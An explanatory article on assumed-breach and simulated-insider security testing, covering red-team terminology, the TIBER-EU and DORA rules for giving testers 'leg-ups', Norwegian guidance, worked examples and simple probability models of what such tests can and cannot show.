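# Assumed-breach and simulated-insider testing

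## What it means to start a security test from the inside

In an assumed-breach test, an organisation gives security testers a position inside its own systems, so that they do not have to break in, and measures what happens from there. A company might give its testers an accounts clerk's laptop and login and ask how far they can get in three weeks, including whether they can take over other machines or reach the payroll database, and whether anyone notices. A simulated-insider test can begin with the same laptop, but the testers play the clerk as a trusted employee who has decided to betray the company. The two tests are easy to confuse in practice, and the difference matters most where an organisation has reason to fear its own staff as well as outsiders. Threat models for the theft of AI model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them can run it) include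 an employee of this kind, recruited or coerced by someone outside.

### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into fifteen tactics, or reasons for acting. Two tactics come before entry. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target, and in resource development, the attacker sets up whatever the operation will need. The next tactic is initial access, in which the attacker gets in, perhaps through a deceptive email or a flaw in an internet-facing server.

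The other twelve tactics come after entry. The attacker runs malicious code, keeps hold of the foothold (the first working position inside), gains higher permissions, steals account names and passwords, learns the layout of the network and moves from system to system. Throughout, the attacker has to communicate with the machines already under control. Two tactics are aimed at the defenders: stealth, which means passing for normal activity, and defence impairment, which means breaking the tools that would reveal the attacker. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split these from a single tactic, defence evasion. At the end the attacker collects data and takes it out, or alters or destroys something. Attackers don't go through the list strictly in order. An intruder may steal a password, use it to reach a second machine, look around and steal another password.

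Starting from the clerk's laptop covers the first three tactics and leaves most of the twelve. The number of tactics skipped is a poor measure of the effort saved, because getting in can be the slowest part of a test and the one that depends most on chance. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a test in which employees ran the programs that CISA's testers had emailed to them, but the programs failed to give the testers access. The testers got in only after they came across a web shell, a small program for running commands on a web server remotely, which was left over from an earlier scheme for reporting vulnerabilities. Without it, they would have had to spend more time finding another way in. In *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), Russel Van Tuyl of SpecterOps, a firm that sells such tests, says the reason to skip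 the entry stage is that it can use up much of the available time without showing what an attacker could do next.

### Penetration tests, red team exercises and who knows about them

A penetration test looks for as many weaknesses as time allows. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) distinguishes it from vulnerability testing, which only checks for known weaknesses. A penetration tester also exploits them to see how far an attacker could get. A red team exercise has a narrower aim. The red team acts as an attacker and tries to reach an agreed objective, such as a particular database, without the defenders, called the blue team, noticing.

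Practitioners distinguish penetration testing from red teaming in slightly different ways. CIS distinguishes them by focus, since a red team imitates the methods of a specific adversary or class of adversaries. SpecterOps distinguishes them by evasion. Its penetration testers make no attempt to hide, so that they can find weaknesses faster, while its red teams hide from defenders who do not know they are coming. Imitation and evasion usually go together, but a team could copy one criminal group's methods without hiding from the defenders.

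Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call a test overt if the IT staff know about it and covert if they do not. Covert testers usually get in through the most rudimentary weaknesses and leave many others unidentified. They also have to work slowly to avoid detection, which makes the test more expensive. But a covert test shows the organisation its everyday security, because the administrators are not on special alert.

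Covert tests are always authorised. Upper management has approved the test, and a few people inside the organisation manage it as it runs. In TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's scheme for testing financial firms, this group is called the control team, and the blue team must not know about the test in advance. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025), the control team plans and manages the whole test, including its risks. Older documents use the term "white team", and CISA uses "trusted agents".

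In *Continuous Penetration Testing*, Joshua Wright, a consultant who teaches for the SANS Institute, describes a test that the blue team knew about. The customer wanted, among other things, to measure how well its security operations centre detected attackers. Wright's team was given a foothold on one machine and quickly shut off the protective software there, but soon lost access. They reconnected and lost it again, then came back from a different internet address and lost it a few minutes later. The rest of the test went the same way, and the testers concluded that the customer's layered defences were very good. The director of the operations centre then explained that he had cancelled holidays, authorised overtime and kept the entire team watching around the clock.

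Wright uses the story to support his article's thesis that testing should be continuous instead of on fixed dates. A covert test would also have solved much of the problem. The numbers from the test in the story were accurate, but they measured the most the centre could do with every resource on duty, and the customer presumably wanted to know how it performed on an ordinary day.

### How much help the testers get

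Between a test that grants nothing and one that grants nearly everything lie several starting positions, here in rough order of the help given.

| Starting position | What the organisation supplies | What the testers can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Permission and limits | Nothing |
| Information | Names, network plans, system details | Part of the reconnaissance |
| Network connection | A place to plug in a device | Getting past the outer defences |
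| Workstation | A laptop with the standard set-up | Taking over a first machine |
| Low-privilege account | An ordinary user's login | Stealing a first password |
| High-privilege account | A developer's or administrator's login | Some or all of the climb to higher permissions |
| Cooperating employee | Someone who lets the testers use a machine in daily use | Tricking a member of staff |
| Tester hired as staff | A job, with the access that goes with it | Borrowing anyone else's identity |

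Much of this scale was already familiar in 2008. Scarfone and colleagues describe internal testers who normally start with the access and information of a general user, but who may be given privileges up to those of a system or network administrator. The testers then try to gain further access. Scarfone and colleagues also explain that an organisation that wants both internal and external tests usually runs the external one first, because testers who have already seen the network from the inside can no longer approach it as an outsider would.

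Commercial tests provide examples for the middle rows of the table. TrustedSec, a testing firm, usually runs an ordinary internal penetration test from a small device that it ships to the client and controls remotely. *Assumed Breach* (Lang, 2024) describes seven starting points for assumed-breach work and what the client must provide for each. The shortest test takes at least one week and needs only a user's login for the company's online accounts and, if necessary, a person who can help with the second login check. Another gives the testers a developer's account on a standard developer's laptop, and they look for passwords written into program code and for access that developers should not have. None of the seven has the organisation put a tester on its own staff, as in the last row of the table.

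The order is only rough. An administrator's account gives far more power than a cooperating clerk does, but the clerk supplies a machine with a history. For his stealthier tests that use an employee, Lang will not accept a spare laptop with a generic login, because attackers rely heavily on signs of a machine's daily use to understand where they are. A fresh laptop has no old messages, habitual connections or half-finished work. Lang touches on a second reason elsewhere, which is that modern defences compare a user's behaviour with weeks or months of that user's past activity, and a new account has none.

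The starting position also doesn't show all the help the testers received. Two of Lang's tests begin with the same cooperating employee. In one, which takes at least two weeks, the client approves the testers' software and servers in advance so the defences let them through, and the test concentrates on what happens next. In the other, which takes at least three weeks, the testers must evade those defences themselves. After either test, the testers could accurately report that they started from an employee's machine, but only the second tests the protective software on that machine. Testers can also receive help partway through a test, as a documented leg-up, and some testing frameworks have written rules for this.

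### Stolen access and authorised access

An assumed-breach test models an outsider who holds something stolen, such as a password, a laptop or control of an employee's computer. Everything this person does on the network is unauthorised. A simulated-insider test models someone who is authorised to use the system, so much of what they do breaks no rule.

In the example of the clerk's laptop again, the testers might play an outsider who has tricked the clerk into running a malicious program. They control the laptop remotely, search it for saved passwords and try to reach a server that the clerk has never used. The defenders spot the unusual connection and cut the laptop off within the hour. This is a good result, and it shows the company that its monitoring can detect such a connection.

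Now suppose the testers play the clerk, whom a competitor is paying. The clerk opens the supplier contracts as usual and, over three weeks, copies the ones the competitor wants. No foreign program runs on the laptop, no one steals a password, and the clerk has permission to read every file. The copying itself may break a rule, or the only breach may be handing over the copies outside the building. If no alarm goes off, the company has learnt that its defences against intruders do little against a disloyal employee who stays within the job. The quick reaction in the first test did not reveal this because the alarms that caught the intruder respond to things the clerk never needs to do.

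Some results do carry over. If the testers in the first scenario had simply read the contracts through the clerk's own account and taken them out unnoticed, the company would have reason to worry about both kinds of thief. Results carry over only where both thieves would act the same way, so fewer apply to both once the testers start behaving like intruders.

Lang's scheme shows how easily assumed-breach and simulated-insider tests are confused. His table matches each of seven starting points to the threats it can represent, and it lists a disgruntled worker for all of them except a compromised web or database server. Yet he describes the two tests with a cooperating employee as simulating a successful social engineering attack, in which an attacker tricks the employee. The testers then install remote control software on the employee's machine and attack the network from it, whereas a disgruntled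 worker would already be at the keyboard. These tests can fairly represent a disgruntled worker if the question is what the worker could reach by hacking. They cover much less of what the worker could take without hacking, and to test that, the testers would have to change their behaviour as well as their starting point.

### Where the method came from

The practice of testing for insiders and intruders together goes back at least to 2008. In that year's NIST guide, Scarfone and colleagues have internal testers take the identity of "a trusted insider or an attacker who has penetrated the perimeter defenses", with no separate instructions for the insider. That was reasonable for a guide about technical weaknesses, since a badly configured server is equally open to either person. The practice may well be older, because the guide replaced an earlier NIST publication on network testing.

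The phrase "assume breach" became prominent through Microsoft. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) announced a white paper on the company's "Assume Breach strategy" and described practices that had been in place for many years. iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers* reports that John Walton, who managed security for Office 365, told a conference in Sydney that he had been spending most of his money on preventing breaches and came to think he needed to prepare for handling them. He linked the shift to a rise in sophisticated insider attacks. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, likewise told customers that an intruder may already be inside undetected, so it could be worth moving resources from prevention towards detection and response.

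This was a policy about where to spend effort, and Walton's red team still had to find its own way in before it could plant backdoors and gather passwords. Microsoft's current documentation still describes assume breach as a mindset that guides investment, design and operations and treats every application, identity and network as already compromised. Its red team attacks live systems by the same steps as a real adversary, without telling the engineers who run them in advance. A company can therefore follow an assume-breach policy without ever running an assumed-breach test.

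Testing firms now use "assumed breach" for a test that starts with access granted by the client. Lang attributes the demand for these tests to better defences. He says testers were used to taking over a client's whole network in a morning, until companies began collecting detailed logs and buying software that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour. Red teams then needed more time to stay hidden, and few clients could pay for months of work. Lang has a commercial interest in this account because he is describing his own firm's market, but it is plausible, since days spent avoiding detection leave fewer for the rest of a fixed-length test.

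Practitioners agree that an assumed-breach test starts with access already in place, but they differ on the rest of the definition. For Wright, the testers assume that a sophisticated attacker already has a foothold and check whether the remaining controls confine the attack to that point, with much of the work going into evading detection. Lang contrasts assumed breach with penetration testing because it follows one scenario, while a penetration test seeks coverage. SpecterOps uses a granted start for both its penetration tests and its red team exercises. In this last usage, which is the most convenient, assumed breach is a starting condition that leaves open whether the testers hide, what they are after and who knows about them. A test can also switch to an assumed breach partway through. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes a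 CISA exercise in which the defenders isolated the first three machines the testers compromised, and the testers then continued from an assumed breach.

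## The written rules for giving testers help

Financial regulators have written some of the most detailed public rules on helping a red team during a test. The two most important documents in the European Union are the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the handbook for TIBER-EU's covert tests on live systems, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which is law. The regulation fills in the details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which authorities select important financial firms and normally require each to undergo such a test at least every three years.

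The Commission modelled the regulation on TIBER-EU, so the two largely agree. However, only DORA and the regulation are legally binding, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which is for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. Neither the regulation nor TIBER-EU governs tests in Britain, where the Bank of England has its own scheme, CBEST.

### Twelve weeks and three phases

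Both documents require at least 12 weeks of active testing. Before testing starts, threat intelligence specialists study who might attack the firm and how, and the firm chooses at least three scenarios from their proposals. Each scenario has one or more flags, which are agreed targets in the systems that support the firm's most important functions. The testers plan every scenario in three phases, called "in" (entering the firm's systems), "through" (moving across them) and "out" (carrying out the attack's objective and then withdrawing). An assumed-breach test starts where the "in" phase ends.

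The testers can run the scenarios at the same time or one after another, but either way they have to fit three intrusions into a few months. The testing firm mnemonic estimates in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that a red team has four to six weeks per scenario, while an advanced attacker has between six months and two years. The estimate is the firm's own, but the 12-week minimum implies a gap of roughly that size. The ECB adds that knowledge of the internal network is often the hardest thing to obtain by legal and ethical means, and that little information about the systems behind critical functions is usually available on the public internet.

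A leg-up is meant to make up for these disadvantages. In Article 1 of the regulation, the European Commission defines it as assistance or information that the control team gives the testers so they can continue along an attack path. The testers must be unable to advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative, which can be because they lack time or resources. Recital 22, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes the help as "occasional" and divides it into information and access.

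Testers plan most of this help in advance. Their test plan lists the leg-ups they may need, what they would use them for, and the deadlines for providing them. The control team and the authority both approve the plan. Article 11 requires the control team to provide the planned leg-ups on time, and allows new or altered ones if the control team and the authority's test managers approve. The ECB ties the help to milestones, so when a deadline passes without success, the control team provides the agreed leg-up if the testers need it.

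Suppose one scenario has criminals trying to alter a bank's payment instructions. The plan gives the testers two weeks to get in and names an ordinary user's login as the leg-up if they fail. When they are still outside on the fifteenth day, the control team gives them the login, which it prepared before the test began, and they spend the remaining weeks trying to reach the payment system.

If the testers reach the flag, the bank has learnt that an intruder with an ordinary login could alter payments. It has also learnt that its outer defences held against this team for two weeks, which a report listing only the captured flag would omit. The ECB explicitly allows a leg-up when testers are stuck because the firm has successfully protected itself.

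The regulation therefore requires the testers' report to list the leg-ups granted, the flags reached and missed, and the attack paths that worked and failed. The firm's summary report to the authority must also list the leg-ups. The attestation, the certificate that the test met the requirements, must give the test's dates, its scope and the length of the active phase, among other things, but it does not have to mention leg-ups. Someone who saw only the certificate for the bank in the example might not learn that the control team had supplied the login. Authorities in other countries that observe a test can find out, because they also receive the summary report.

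### Help before the start and after discovery

A firm can also give information before testing begins. The ECB calls this a grey-box test, as opposed to a black-box test, in which the testers receive nothing. The firm decides how much to disclose. The ECB advises firms to be generous because, in its experience, those that give more relevant information gain more from the test, though it provides no figures. The specialists who prepare the scenarios may receive only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without moral, ethical or legal restraint.

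Information and time can partly replace each other. Under recital 20, how long the active phase should last depends partly on the supporting information the firm supplies, although the phase can never be shorter than 12 weeks. A firm that hands over a network plan may save its testers several weeks of exploration, but the blue team then loses the chance to detect that exploration.

Giving the testers more access does not help when an employee discovers them and cannot be diverted, because the blue team may now know about the test. Article 11 requires the control team to propose a way of continuing that preserves secrecy. In exceptional circumstances, and as a last resort, the firm can switch to purple teaming, in which testers and defenders work together. In one form, which recital 23 calls "catch-and-release", the testers carry on until the defenders detect them and then resume. Time spent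 purple teaming counts towards the 12-week minimum. A firm could therefore complete the minimum period with its defenders on alert for part of it, and the summary report has to state the conditions under which this happened.

The EU documents leave much of the practical detail open. For more on leg-ups, the ECB refers readers to its *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), which covers the control team's membership and duties but not leg-ups. The ECB's guidance on writing the test plan does have a section on them. mnemonic complains that TIBER-EU and its national versions often fail to explain when or how to use leg-ups. Norway's central bank had already partly addressed this.

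### Norway's reasons and types

Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) accompanies the Norwegian version of TIBER-EU. It predates the EU regulation. Norges Bank accepts three reasons for giving help:

- Time: real attackers can spend longer on a task than the test allows.
- Resources: real attackers may have money or computing power that the testers lack.
- Ethics: real attackers do things that testers must not do, such as setting off a fire alarm to empty a building.

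mnemonic adds a fourth reason, operational and IT risk. Testers have to avoid damaging the firm's systems and must not expose the whole test, whereas a criminal who is about to demand a ransom may not mind being noticed.

Help also comes in three types. Information might be the name of a security product or the location of a target. Assistance means doing a task for the testers, usually one that requires being in the building. Access means a device, an account or a connection to the internal network. Norges Bank prefers information to access because information helps the testers less. mnemonic puts information first, then assistance, then access, and asks for the least help that will move the scenario forward.

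The order keeps testers from skipping more of the attack than necessary. If they are stuck only because they cannot find a server, giving them its address lets them continue, but they still have to break into it. Giving them an administrator's login would also let them continue, but the test would not show whether they could have broken in.

Norges Bank illustrates the scheme with sample leg-ups, each with a condition for using it:

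| Help | What it stands in for | When the testers may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of target systems | Time to map the network thoroughly | Searching has become too slow, and they could fairly be expected to succeed eventually |
| Name and version of the software that monitors computers | Knowledge an attacker could gain with time or money | They have repeatedly failed to evade it |
| A password they hold only in scrambled form | Computing power to recover it | They have tried to recover it, and more time and computing power might succeed |
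| An accomplice who runs their program | An employee who eventually falls for a deceptive email | Repeated emails have failed because staff did not comply |
| A way to run commands on a system | A previously unknown flaw that an attacker finds or buys | They have tried several routes for a reasonable time |
| A planted device | An insider whom the testers have not recruited | The scenario is not feasible within their ethical limits or resources |
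| A better connection to the network | The same access over a slow, cautious connection | The slowness reduces the value of the test, and the new connection gives no greater access |

For most of these kinds of help, the testers must first try and fail, which gives the blue team a chance to see the attempt. The exception is the planted device, which is allowed only if the scenario is not feasible but does not require the testers to attempt a recruitment first.

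Norges Bank is looser than the EU regulation on one point, since it allows a leg-up that saves time but is "not strictly necessary" for the test to continue. Under the Commission's definition, the testers must be unable to advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. If they could find a server's address in two days and had plenty of time left, the Norwegian wording would allow the control team to give them the address, but the EU wording hardly would. In practice, testers with three scenarios and a deadline can usually argue that time is short, so the difference may be small.

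### What the control team may not hand over

The ECB says the control team should not give the testers direct access to the flags or switch off security controls. Norges Bank also bans both. It reasons that a test with a security control disabled would no longer reflect the firm's real capability, and that giving the testers a flag would leave nothing to learn from that part of the attack.

Norges Bank makes an exception for intermediate flags, such as login details that the testers need to reach the final target. It also advises against giving testers access to critical, highly privileged accounts where a mistake could seriously disrupt the business. Testers can still have that access if the control team knows the system well enough to guide them, or brings in an expert who does.

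The regulation has no such list of banned help. It allows the authority to approve a test plan only if the plan ensures an effective test, so an authority could reasonably reject one that relied on disabled controls. But the explicit bans for a DORA test come from a handbook that is not legally binding.

Telling the testers which monitoring software a firm uses is close to the limit of what is permitted, since it makes the software easier to evade. It is still permitted because the software stays on and the testers have to get past it. This help simulates an attacker who has researched the firm, whereas disabling the software would simulate an attack on a firm with weaker defenses.

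### The accomplice clicker and the planted device

The rules forbid testers from recruiting or coercing real employees. In its guide for large banks, the ECB tells the tested bank to agree with its providers on a list of forbidden actions, such as blackmail and harming, threatening or bribing employees. The ECB also says that placing people in a firm under various guises to gather intelligence needs legal scrutiny. Testers may be able to pose as someone else if the law allows it, but a scenario that requires a corrupt or frightened employee needs a substitute.

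The accomplice clicker stands in for an employee who has been deceived. A member of the control team, or someone acting for it, knowingly runs the testers' program on a computer connected to the internal network. Norges Bank justifies this by assuming that an employee would eventually fall for a deceptive email, especially one using the cruel pretexts that testers must avoid. The click replaces only the employee's mistake, so the firm's protective software may still block the program and keep the testers from gaining access.

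For this reason, Norges Bank limits the leg-up to cases where staff did not fall for the emails. If staff had opened the program and the security software had stopped it, the same software would normally stop it when a volunteer clicked. Where the outer defences are too strong, Norges Bank has a separate leg-up, an ordinary user's account, which takes the testers straight to the "through" phase.

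Using an accomplice also leaves out some of what employees do for security. An employee may report a suspicious email, or notice something odd after clicking and call the help desk, but an accomplice who clicks on request will do neither. The emails that must fail before an accomplice is used test some of this, but nothing tests what a victim does after clicking.

The planted device goes further, because it stands in for a willing insider. The testers prepare a small device with its own outside connection, such as a mobile link, and the control team plugs it into the firm's network. The test can then show whether the firm notices an unknown device and what an attacker could reach through it. It skips the approach to the employee, the employee's decision, and any chance that the employee or a colleague reports the approach. The control team can also place the device without showing the nervousness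 or making the unexplained visit to another floor that might expose a real accomplice.

Norges Bank treats both leg-ups as assistance in its main text, but in its worked examples it classes the accomplice as access and the device as both assistance and access. The overlap makes sense, since someone who performs one small task inside a firm can give an outsider a way in. But the employee performs a single act in both cases, so neither leg-up represents an insider who uses ordinary permissions over several months. To test for that, a firm would need a scenario that starts with an employee's account and knowledge. Norges Bank allows such scenarios and considers them no less valid than an attack from outside.

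### Making a test account look ordinary

Many leg-ups require an account, and the blue team may notice when a new one appears. Norges Bank warns that a badly prepared account can distort the test in two ways. The defenders may become suspicious and watch the account unusually closely, which makes the tested firm's monitoring appear better than it is. This can happen if the control team creates the account under a tester's real name, because a brief internet search may show that the new colleague works for a security firm. The defenders may also recognise a test account and assume its odd behaviour is harmless, in which case the monitoring appears worse than it is.

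A test account should give nobody a reason to look at it twice. Norges Bank advises the control team to choose a common name and check that it does not belong to someone known in cybersecurity. The account should go through the usual procedure for new staff, with a plausible department, manager and set of permissions. If the test needs several accounts, different people should request them at different times and for different departments, since a blue team that discovers one false account may search for others like it. Equipment should go to an address that nobody can connect with the testing firm.

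Accounts, login tokens and devices can take weeks to arrange, according to mnemonic, and Norges Bank recommends starting well before the test. In some advanced scenarios, the firm may have to take a tester through its process for new staff. High-privilege accounts are harder to create, and if the firm cannot create one, it may have to lend the testers the login of an existing account.

Even a carefully prepared account is new, so it lacks the history that some defences rely on. As a partial solution, Norges Bank suggests reviving the account of an employee who has just left. That account has a history, but the testers will probably behave differently from its previous owner, and a careful blue team should investigate when a departed employee's account becomes active again. A firm that revives one is therefore partly testing how well it closes old accounts, and should interpret the result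 accordingly.

### Three leg-ups from one test

mnemonic describes three leg-ups from a recent TIBER test, and they show what the rules mean in practice. In the first, the testers were after a custom-built application about which they could find almost nothing, inside or outside the organisation. They searched the network for a full week and then asked for the application's addresses, machine names and network locations. The control team supplied them. The leg-up skipped the rest of the search, and the testers later concluded that they could have pieced together most of the information themselves.

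The testers insisted on searching first so that the blue team had a fair chance to detect them. That week of searching was still a real test, and so was the attack on the application, since knowing its address did not give them access. The test lost only its ability to show whether the blue team would have caught a search lasting three weeks or three months.

In the second example, the testers already controlled a Windows server that highly privileged administrators occasionally used. When one of these administrators logged in, the testers could steal the digital ticket that proves the administrator's identity to other systems. Waiting for a login would have taken too long, so the control team had another administrator with the same group memberships log in. The testers stole that person's ticket and used it to move to other systems.

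The leg-up spared the testers the wait for the right person to come along, but they still had to steal a ticket. mnemonic points out that receiving a password would have left different traces, because stealing and reusing a ticket produces signs that the blue team can look for. The testers also had to prove beforehand that they could steal such tickets. But a real attacker would have had to stay hidden on the server during the wait, so the blue team lost a chance to find an intruder.

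Asking an administrator for help can also give the test away, because an odd request to log in to a particular server may lead them to guess what is going on. The European Commission wants as few people as possible to know about a test, and each leg-up that needs a helper makes this harder. The regulation lists running IT infrastructure among the blue team's typical tasks, and the control team must consult the test managers before it involves any member of the blue team.

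The testers skipped the most in the third example, where they were imitating an attacker that usually breaks into web servers and leaves a web shell for running commands on them. The organisation had only a few relevant servers facing the internet, and the testers found no usable flaw in weeks of attempts. The control team first gave them some details about file locations on a server, but this didn't help. With the authority's agreement, the control team then installed a web shell that the testers had designed, and they used it to complete the whole scenario.

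This removed the break-in from the test, along with any traces it would have left, so the blue team had no chance to detect the attack at that point. The rest of the test realistically checked whether the defenders could spot a stealthy web shell on their own server and stop the person using it. mnemonic admits that it gave up some realism and that this is about as far as it is willing to go. It argues that the organisation learnt far more than it would have if the testers had spent the remaining time hunting for unlikely flaws.

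The argument is convincing as long as the report keeps the two results separate. The test showed what an attacker with a web shell could do. The weeks of failure were only mild evidence that placing one would be difficult, because the imitated attacker has far more time and money than the testers had. mnemonic's practice helps keep the results separate by giving every leg-up a code, recording the reason and the condition for using it, and describing in the final report how the testers used it. A leg-up from one scenario also cannot be reused directly in another, so a login granted in the first does not become the starting point of the second.

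### What the rules cannot show

mnemonic chose these examples as good illustrations, and it sells the kind of test they describe. They show that testers can apply the rules sensibly, and they may not be typical. The rules themselves are evidence only of what regulators permit. They do not establish that a test with leg-ups finds weaknesses that an unaided team would miss, or that testers with a granted login behave like an attacker who stole one. Nor do they show how often control teams give more help than they should.

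The authorities could answer some of these questions, because every summary report under the regulation must list the leg-ups used, the flags reached and the blue team's detections. Someone could compare how often testers needed help to get in with how often the defenders noticed them afterwards. But the reports describe weaknesses in live banking systems, and the ECB wants firms to tightly restrict who can read them. National authorities may share anonymised lessons with a central TIBER-EU office at the ECB. The regulation does not require anyone to publish how many tests used leg-ups, or which kinds.

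## What a test that starts inside can prove

When the control team gives testers a login, they have more time for the later stages, but the test no longer measures how hard it is to get in. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long entry would have taken and how closely the login matches the access a real attacker would have.

### The chance of entry and the chance of success afterwards

An outsider who wants a company's data has to get in, and then has to reach the data from wherever they got in. Each route into the company has its own chance of entry and its own chance of success afterwards, so the overall risk is a sum over the routes:

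$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_i P(\text{entry}_i) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{entry}_i)$$

The vertical bar means "given". Entry by route *i* means the attacker got in by that route first, so an attacker who uses two routes counts only once. The table applies the formula to one company, with invented numbers.

| Route | Chance of entry | Chance of success after that entry | Contribution to the risk |
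|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive email to staff | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Flaw in a web server | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Employee who helps the attacker | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| All routes | | | 12.8% |

Testers who start from a clerk's laptop, as if the clerk had opened a malicious email, can estimate only the 20% in the top row. They learn nothing about the 30%. They learn little about the other two routes, because a web server and a disloyal employee's account have different connections and permissions.

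If the company buys a better email filter that halves the chance of entry by email, the overall risk falls from 12.8% to 9.8%. Tests from the clerk's laptop would give the same 20% before and after the purchase. A company that relied on them alone would see no benefit from the filter and might spend its whole next budget on the internal network. *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, by Durán, Wyss and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a similar problem in the protection of nuclear facilities. Analysts who assume an attack and study its course can consider only measures that would make that attack fail and miss others, such as keeping attackers from the information they need for planning.

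The formula also includes the chance that anyone will attack at all, which no test can measure. The 30% in the table is therefore the chance that a capable attacker gets in by email if one tries. Durán and colleagues estimate that, for extreme but very rare attacks, the chance that anyone will try is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

Attackers also respond to defences. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, argues that all the terms in the security risk equation depend on one another, because an attacker compares opportunities and can switch targets. In the invented example, attackers who meet the new email filter might concentrate on the web server. If this raised the chance of entry there from 10% to 16%, the overall risk would return to 12.8%. Wyss cites Norman Rasmussen, who led a major study of nuclear reactor safety, as saying in 1976 that he did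 not believe anyone could quantify security risks with the methods used for accidents. The formula can still show which part of the risk a test examined, but a company should be wary of using it to calculate a single figure for the overall risk.

### What a 12-week test has time for

A second set of invented numbers illustrates the time budget. A test with one scenario lasts 12 weeks. Testers who are still outside have a 15% chance of getting in each week. Once inside, they need six weeks to test the later stages fully, so they must get in by the end of week six.

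The chance that the testers fail six weeks running is 0.85 to the sixth power, or about 38%, so they get in early enough in about 62% of tests. In about 14%, they never get in. In the rest, nearly a quarter, they get in during the second half and run out of time.

The control team can avoid this by giving the testers a foothold at an agreed point. If it does so after three weeks without entry, at least nine weeks remain, so every test has the time it needs. The testers still have about a 39% chance of getting in on their own within those three weeks.

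| When the control team helps | Testers earn their entry | At least six weeks left inside | At least eight weeks left inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86% | 62% | 48% |
| At the start | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| After week three | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| After week six | 62% | 100% | 48% |

If the later stages need six weeks, as estimated, waiting until the end of week six to help looks better than helping after week three, because more teams earn their entry and all of them still have enough time. But if the later stages need eight weeks, a test with help after week six has enough time in only 48% of cases, the same as a test with no help. Helping after week three leaves some spare time.

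Most real tests allow less time than this, because several scenarios share the 12 weeks. mnemonic's upper estimate was six weeks per scenario. If the testers need three of those weeks inside, and the weekly chance of entry is still 15%, they get in early enough only 39% of the time.

A real attacker with the same skill has more time than the testers. Over six months, which mnemonic takes as the minimum for an advanced attacker, the chance of getting in rises to almost 99%. A company that kept the testers out for all 12 weeks would therefore have little reason to feel safe from an equally skilled but patient attacker.

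The constant 15% weekly chance of entry is a simplification. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes a model by McQueen and colleagues that divides an attack into stages, such as breaching the perimeter and gaining privileges. Each transition between stages has its own random duration, which combines three processes with different distributions. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) adds that successive attempts can depend on one another, since an attacker who fails may try a more sophisticated attack next. The weekly chance could then rise over time, though it could also fall if testers try their best ideas first. The results are also sensitive to the figure chosen. Entry comes early enough in 26% of the 12-week tests at 5% a week, and in 88% at 30% a week.

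### How a granted start distorts the later stages

A test that starts inside the network can mislead a company even about what happens after entry. One reason is that the test may start somewhere a real attacker would not land. *Cochise* (2026), for example, describes a program that lets a language model attack a practice network. The program starts on a machine inside that network running Kali, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. This is convenient for comparing models, but an intruder in a real company would more likely start on an office computer, with protective software running and a user who might notice something odd. Testers who start on a Kali machine don't have to bring in tools without setting off an alarm, so they may get further than a real attacker would.

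A test can also understate what an attacker could do, since testers who start from the kind of spare laptop that Lang refuses may do worse than an attacker on a real employee's machine. The choice of employee also matters, and Lang prefers one who does not work in IT, presumably because IT staff often have unusual access.

A team that breaks in on its own won't necessarily get a typical foothold either. When CISA's team came across a leftover web shell in one test, it was largely chance where they landed. A company that grants the access can at least choose a starting position it has reason to worry about, and a different one next time.

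Starting the testers inside also removes the alarms that an attacker might have set off on the way in. Defenders may be able to link an odd email on Monday with an odd login on Thursday, but if the control team supplied the login, there was no email to link. Suppose that defenders investigate only after two warnings, and that an attack has four chances to produce one, two during entry and two afterwards. If each chance produces a warning half the time, independently of the others, the defenders will get at least two warnings in 11 attacks out of 16, or about 69%. If the testers skip the entry, the defenders need both of the later warnings, which happens only 25% of the time, so they look much worse even though they are just as competent.

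The European Commission's regulation offers a partial remedy. After the active phase, testers and defenders work through the test together, and recital 24 suggests they can return to planned scenarios the testers were unable to complete. They could then try the skipped entry and see whether it produces a warning. But because the defenders would be watching for the entry, the result would be poor evidence of whether an analyst on an ordinary day would have linked the warning to anything.

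The stages of an attack also affect one another. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) contains a common kind of simplified model that explicitly assumes the steps are independent, so the chance of completing a series of steps is the product of the chances of completing each one. If the steps were independent, a company could measure entry in one test and the later stages in another, then multiply the results.

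The assumption often fails because the same organisation runs all the defences. Suppose half the companies in an industry are careful and half are careless. At a careful company, an attacker has a 20% chance of getting in and, once inside, a 20% chance of succeeding. At a careless company, both chances are 80%.

- If every company grants a start, the testers succeed in 50% of tests.
- If testers have to earn their entry, those who get in go on to succeed 68% of the time, because most of them are inside careless companies.
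- Multiplying the average chance of entry by the success rate after a granted start gives an overall risk of 25%, but the true figure is 34%.

Equally skilled testers succeed more often after breaking in than after being given a login, because getting in is itself a sign of weak security. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013), a paper on working out causes from data, illustrates the difference with a sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who has just turned it on can infer neither. Similarly, a break-in gives a company some reason to suspect its other defences, which a login from the control team does not.

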